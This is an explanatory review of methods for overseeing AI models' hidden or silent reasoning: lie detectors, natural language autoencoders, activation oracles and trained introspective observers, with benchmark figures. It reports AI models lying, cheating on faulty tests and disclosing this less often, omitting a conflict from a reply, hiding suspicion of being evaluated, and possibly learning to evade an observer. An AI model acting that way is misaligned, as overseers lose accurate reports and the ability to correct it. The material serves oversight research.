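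The researchers tried several lie detectors on 13 such models and on models prompted to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. Detectors that used activations or token probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. A judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained models, but this test favored it because the researchers had confirmed the models' hidden beliefs by reading their chains of thought. The judge would also have nothing to read if the computation were silent.

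Models sometimes disclose a problem after behaving badly. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 44 model versions working as agents whose instructions conflicted with a faulty test. About 83% of the final reports from agents that had not cheated mentioned the conflict, compared with 51% from agents that had cheated, so disclosure was less common where an overseer most needed it. These estimates correct for disclosures that an automatic search missed. The gap does not prove deliberate concealment, since a careless agent might both cheat and write a poor report.

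### Reading the activations instead

An overseer with access to a model's activations doesn't have to rely on what it reports. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to turn activations into readable text. A *natural language autoencoder* has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, which the researchers score as

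score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one example of silent arithmetic, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a tool that they had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the disagreement. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result. At the answer token, the descriptions also referred to something being incorrect. A separate analysis of the network's features supported the main part of this account. The descriptions therefore revealed a result that Opus had not yet written and a conflict that it left out of its reply, though in this case the error was in the tool, not in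 the silent calculation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer these descriptions to a follow-up question for two reasons. A question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, while the verbalizer receives only one activation. A question also relies on the model to answer honestly. They tested the method on whether Opus suspected that it was being evaluated. The descriptions showed this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. Opus never mentioned the suspicion on 7 of those 10 evaluations.

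Opus might have reported its suspicion if asked, so this doesn't show that the method can read what a model is unable to report. A more direct test is to inject concepts outside the J-space, where models seldom name them. In an informal experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the autoencoder named injected concepts both inside and outside the J-space, while the model never named those outside. But the experimenter chose the J-space boundary after trying several, and with an earlier one the model had named only concepts on the side it supposedly couldn't report. The result is promising, but the experiment needs to be repeated with the boundary fixed in advance.

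### Can a reader trust the descriptions?

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions help a reader tell a true account from a false one. The false accounts came from changing one or two claims in a true account of a conversation. Some readers saw the autoencoder's description, while others saw the conversation itself. Denamganaï scored each by how much its evidence helped:

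gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) / (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)

For example, if a reader scored 0.4 with shuffled descriptions and 0.52 with the right ones, the gain would be 0.12 out of a possible 0.6, or 20%. A language model that read the descriptions had a gain of 12% for Qwen2.5 7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. When it read the conversation, its gain was 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from.

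An overseer who has the conversation doesn't need a description of what it contains. A second test is more relevant to silent computation because it concerned information about the model's processing that was absent from the text. The models answered multiple-choice questions without a chain of thought, and some prompts contained a hint. Denamganaï ran each question again without the hint to find out whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could learn little from them about its influence.

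A high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee an accurate description. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "right" for activations that represent "wrong", and the reconstructor learned to reverse the words. The reconstructor would recover the activations just as accurately, but a person reading the description would take the opposite meaning from it. Denamganaï proves a general version of this. In practice, the failure seems to have had a different cause, because for Qwen, a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer did just as well. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue similarly in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. They compare this to a person's sincere but mistaken account of their own thinking.

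The descriptions also contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that true claims were more likely to recur at several tokens. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and confirm anything important by another method. This is a serious limitation for silent calculation, where the difference between 21 and 22 is the kind of detail the verbalizer might invent. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) points out that the verbalizer can also draw on its own knowledge. Because it starts as a copy of the model, it may share the false belief behind an error.

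Overseers can also read activations with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its answers come without a measure of confidence, so *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate one. The oracles' task was to recover a secret word that a model had learned but never wrote. The best method was to list the possible words in advance and have the oracle score each one. An overseer could try the same with the possible values of an intermediate sum, but nobody knows in advance which values an unexpected error might produce.

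Compute also limits these methods. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Linear probes need far less compute, but an overseer has to decide beforehand what to look for.

### Asking the model or reading it?

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares self-report with several outside methods on Qwen3.6 27B. The tests covered misconduct such as changing an answer to please the user, falsely claiming to have run code, and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers also trained an *observer*, a separate role within the same model that answers questions about the assistant. They rewarded it only for accuracy and kept its answers out of the text that the assistant reads, so questioning it doesn't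 affect the assistant's later replies. The average AUROCs were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Asking an assistant with general honesty training | 0.864 |
| Asking an assistant with the observer's training | 0.877 |
| Asking the observer | 0.907 |

Reading the activations was only slightly better than asking the untrained assistant, so access to activations doesn't by itself make a method more reliable. Training helped more. After the observer's training, even the AUROC from asking the assistant rose from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers aren't sure why. The assistant may have learned to report its behaviour better, or the behaviour may have become easier to detect.

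The observer's advantage may come partly from privileged access. Two larger models that received the same training data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that sharing the assistant's weights helps. But an outside model without this training scored 0.828 by reading the transcript, so the two larger models may have been poor judges. The researchers also acknowledge that the observer may have learned to predict the assistant's behaviour without reading its internal state. None of the tests involved a failed silent calculation, and one had only 40 examples.

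### Using a report as one source of evidence

Researchers studying these methods generally advise combining them. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* presents the observer as a complement to reading transcripts, chains of thought and activations. It also warns against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since the assistant might learn to evade the observer instead of behaving better. Ferrara recommends checking a model's testimony against an internal measurement before relying on it. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could contribute to a wider audit, but that current ones can't justify, for example, 95% confidence that a model has no hidden goal.

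Many overseers can't follow all of this advice, because companies that use a closed model have no access to its activations, and some of the models that do the most silent reasoning are closed. Lacking activations may matter little for some purposes. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to signals from the output raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. On a second task, where the output signals were already close to perfect, the gain was at most 0.004. The study covered only two models. It also scored only their answers, so activations might still be much more useful for finding a faulty silent step behind a right answer.

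Even an imperfect report can help people decide what to check. If a reviewer had time for only 93 of Gemma's 1,000 answers, checking the 93 that Gemma flagged would uncover about 78 errors, compared with about 23 if the reviewer picked answers at random. The report is useful in this way as long as flagged answers are wrong more often than others, even if the model has no privileged access to its own computation and can't accurately explain what went wrong.

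To measure how reliable the model's flags are, the overseer needs test questions that resemble the real work and have known answers. If the model will answer without a chain of thought when deployed, it should do so in the test as well. The overseer should also keep checking a random sample of the answers that the model accepts. With Gemma's figures, a sample of 100 would contain about 18 errors. If reviewers began to find 30, they would know that the screening had become less reliable, even if the model flagged as many answers as before.
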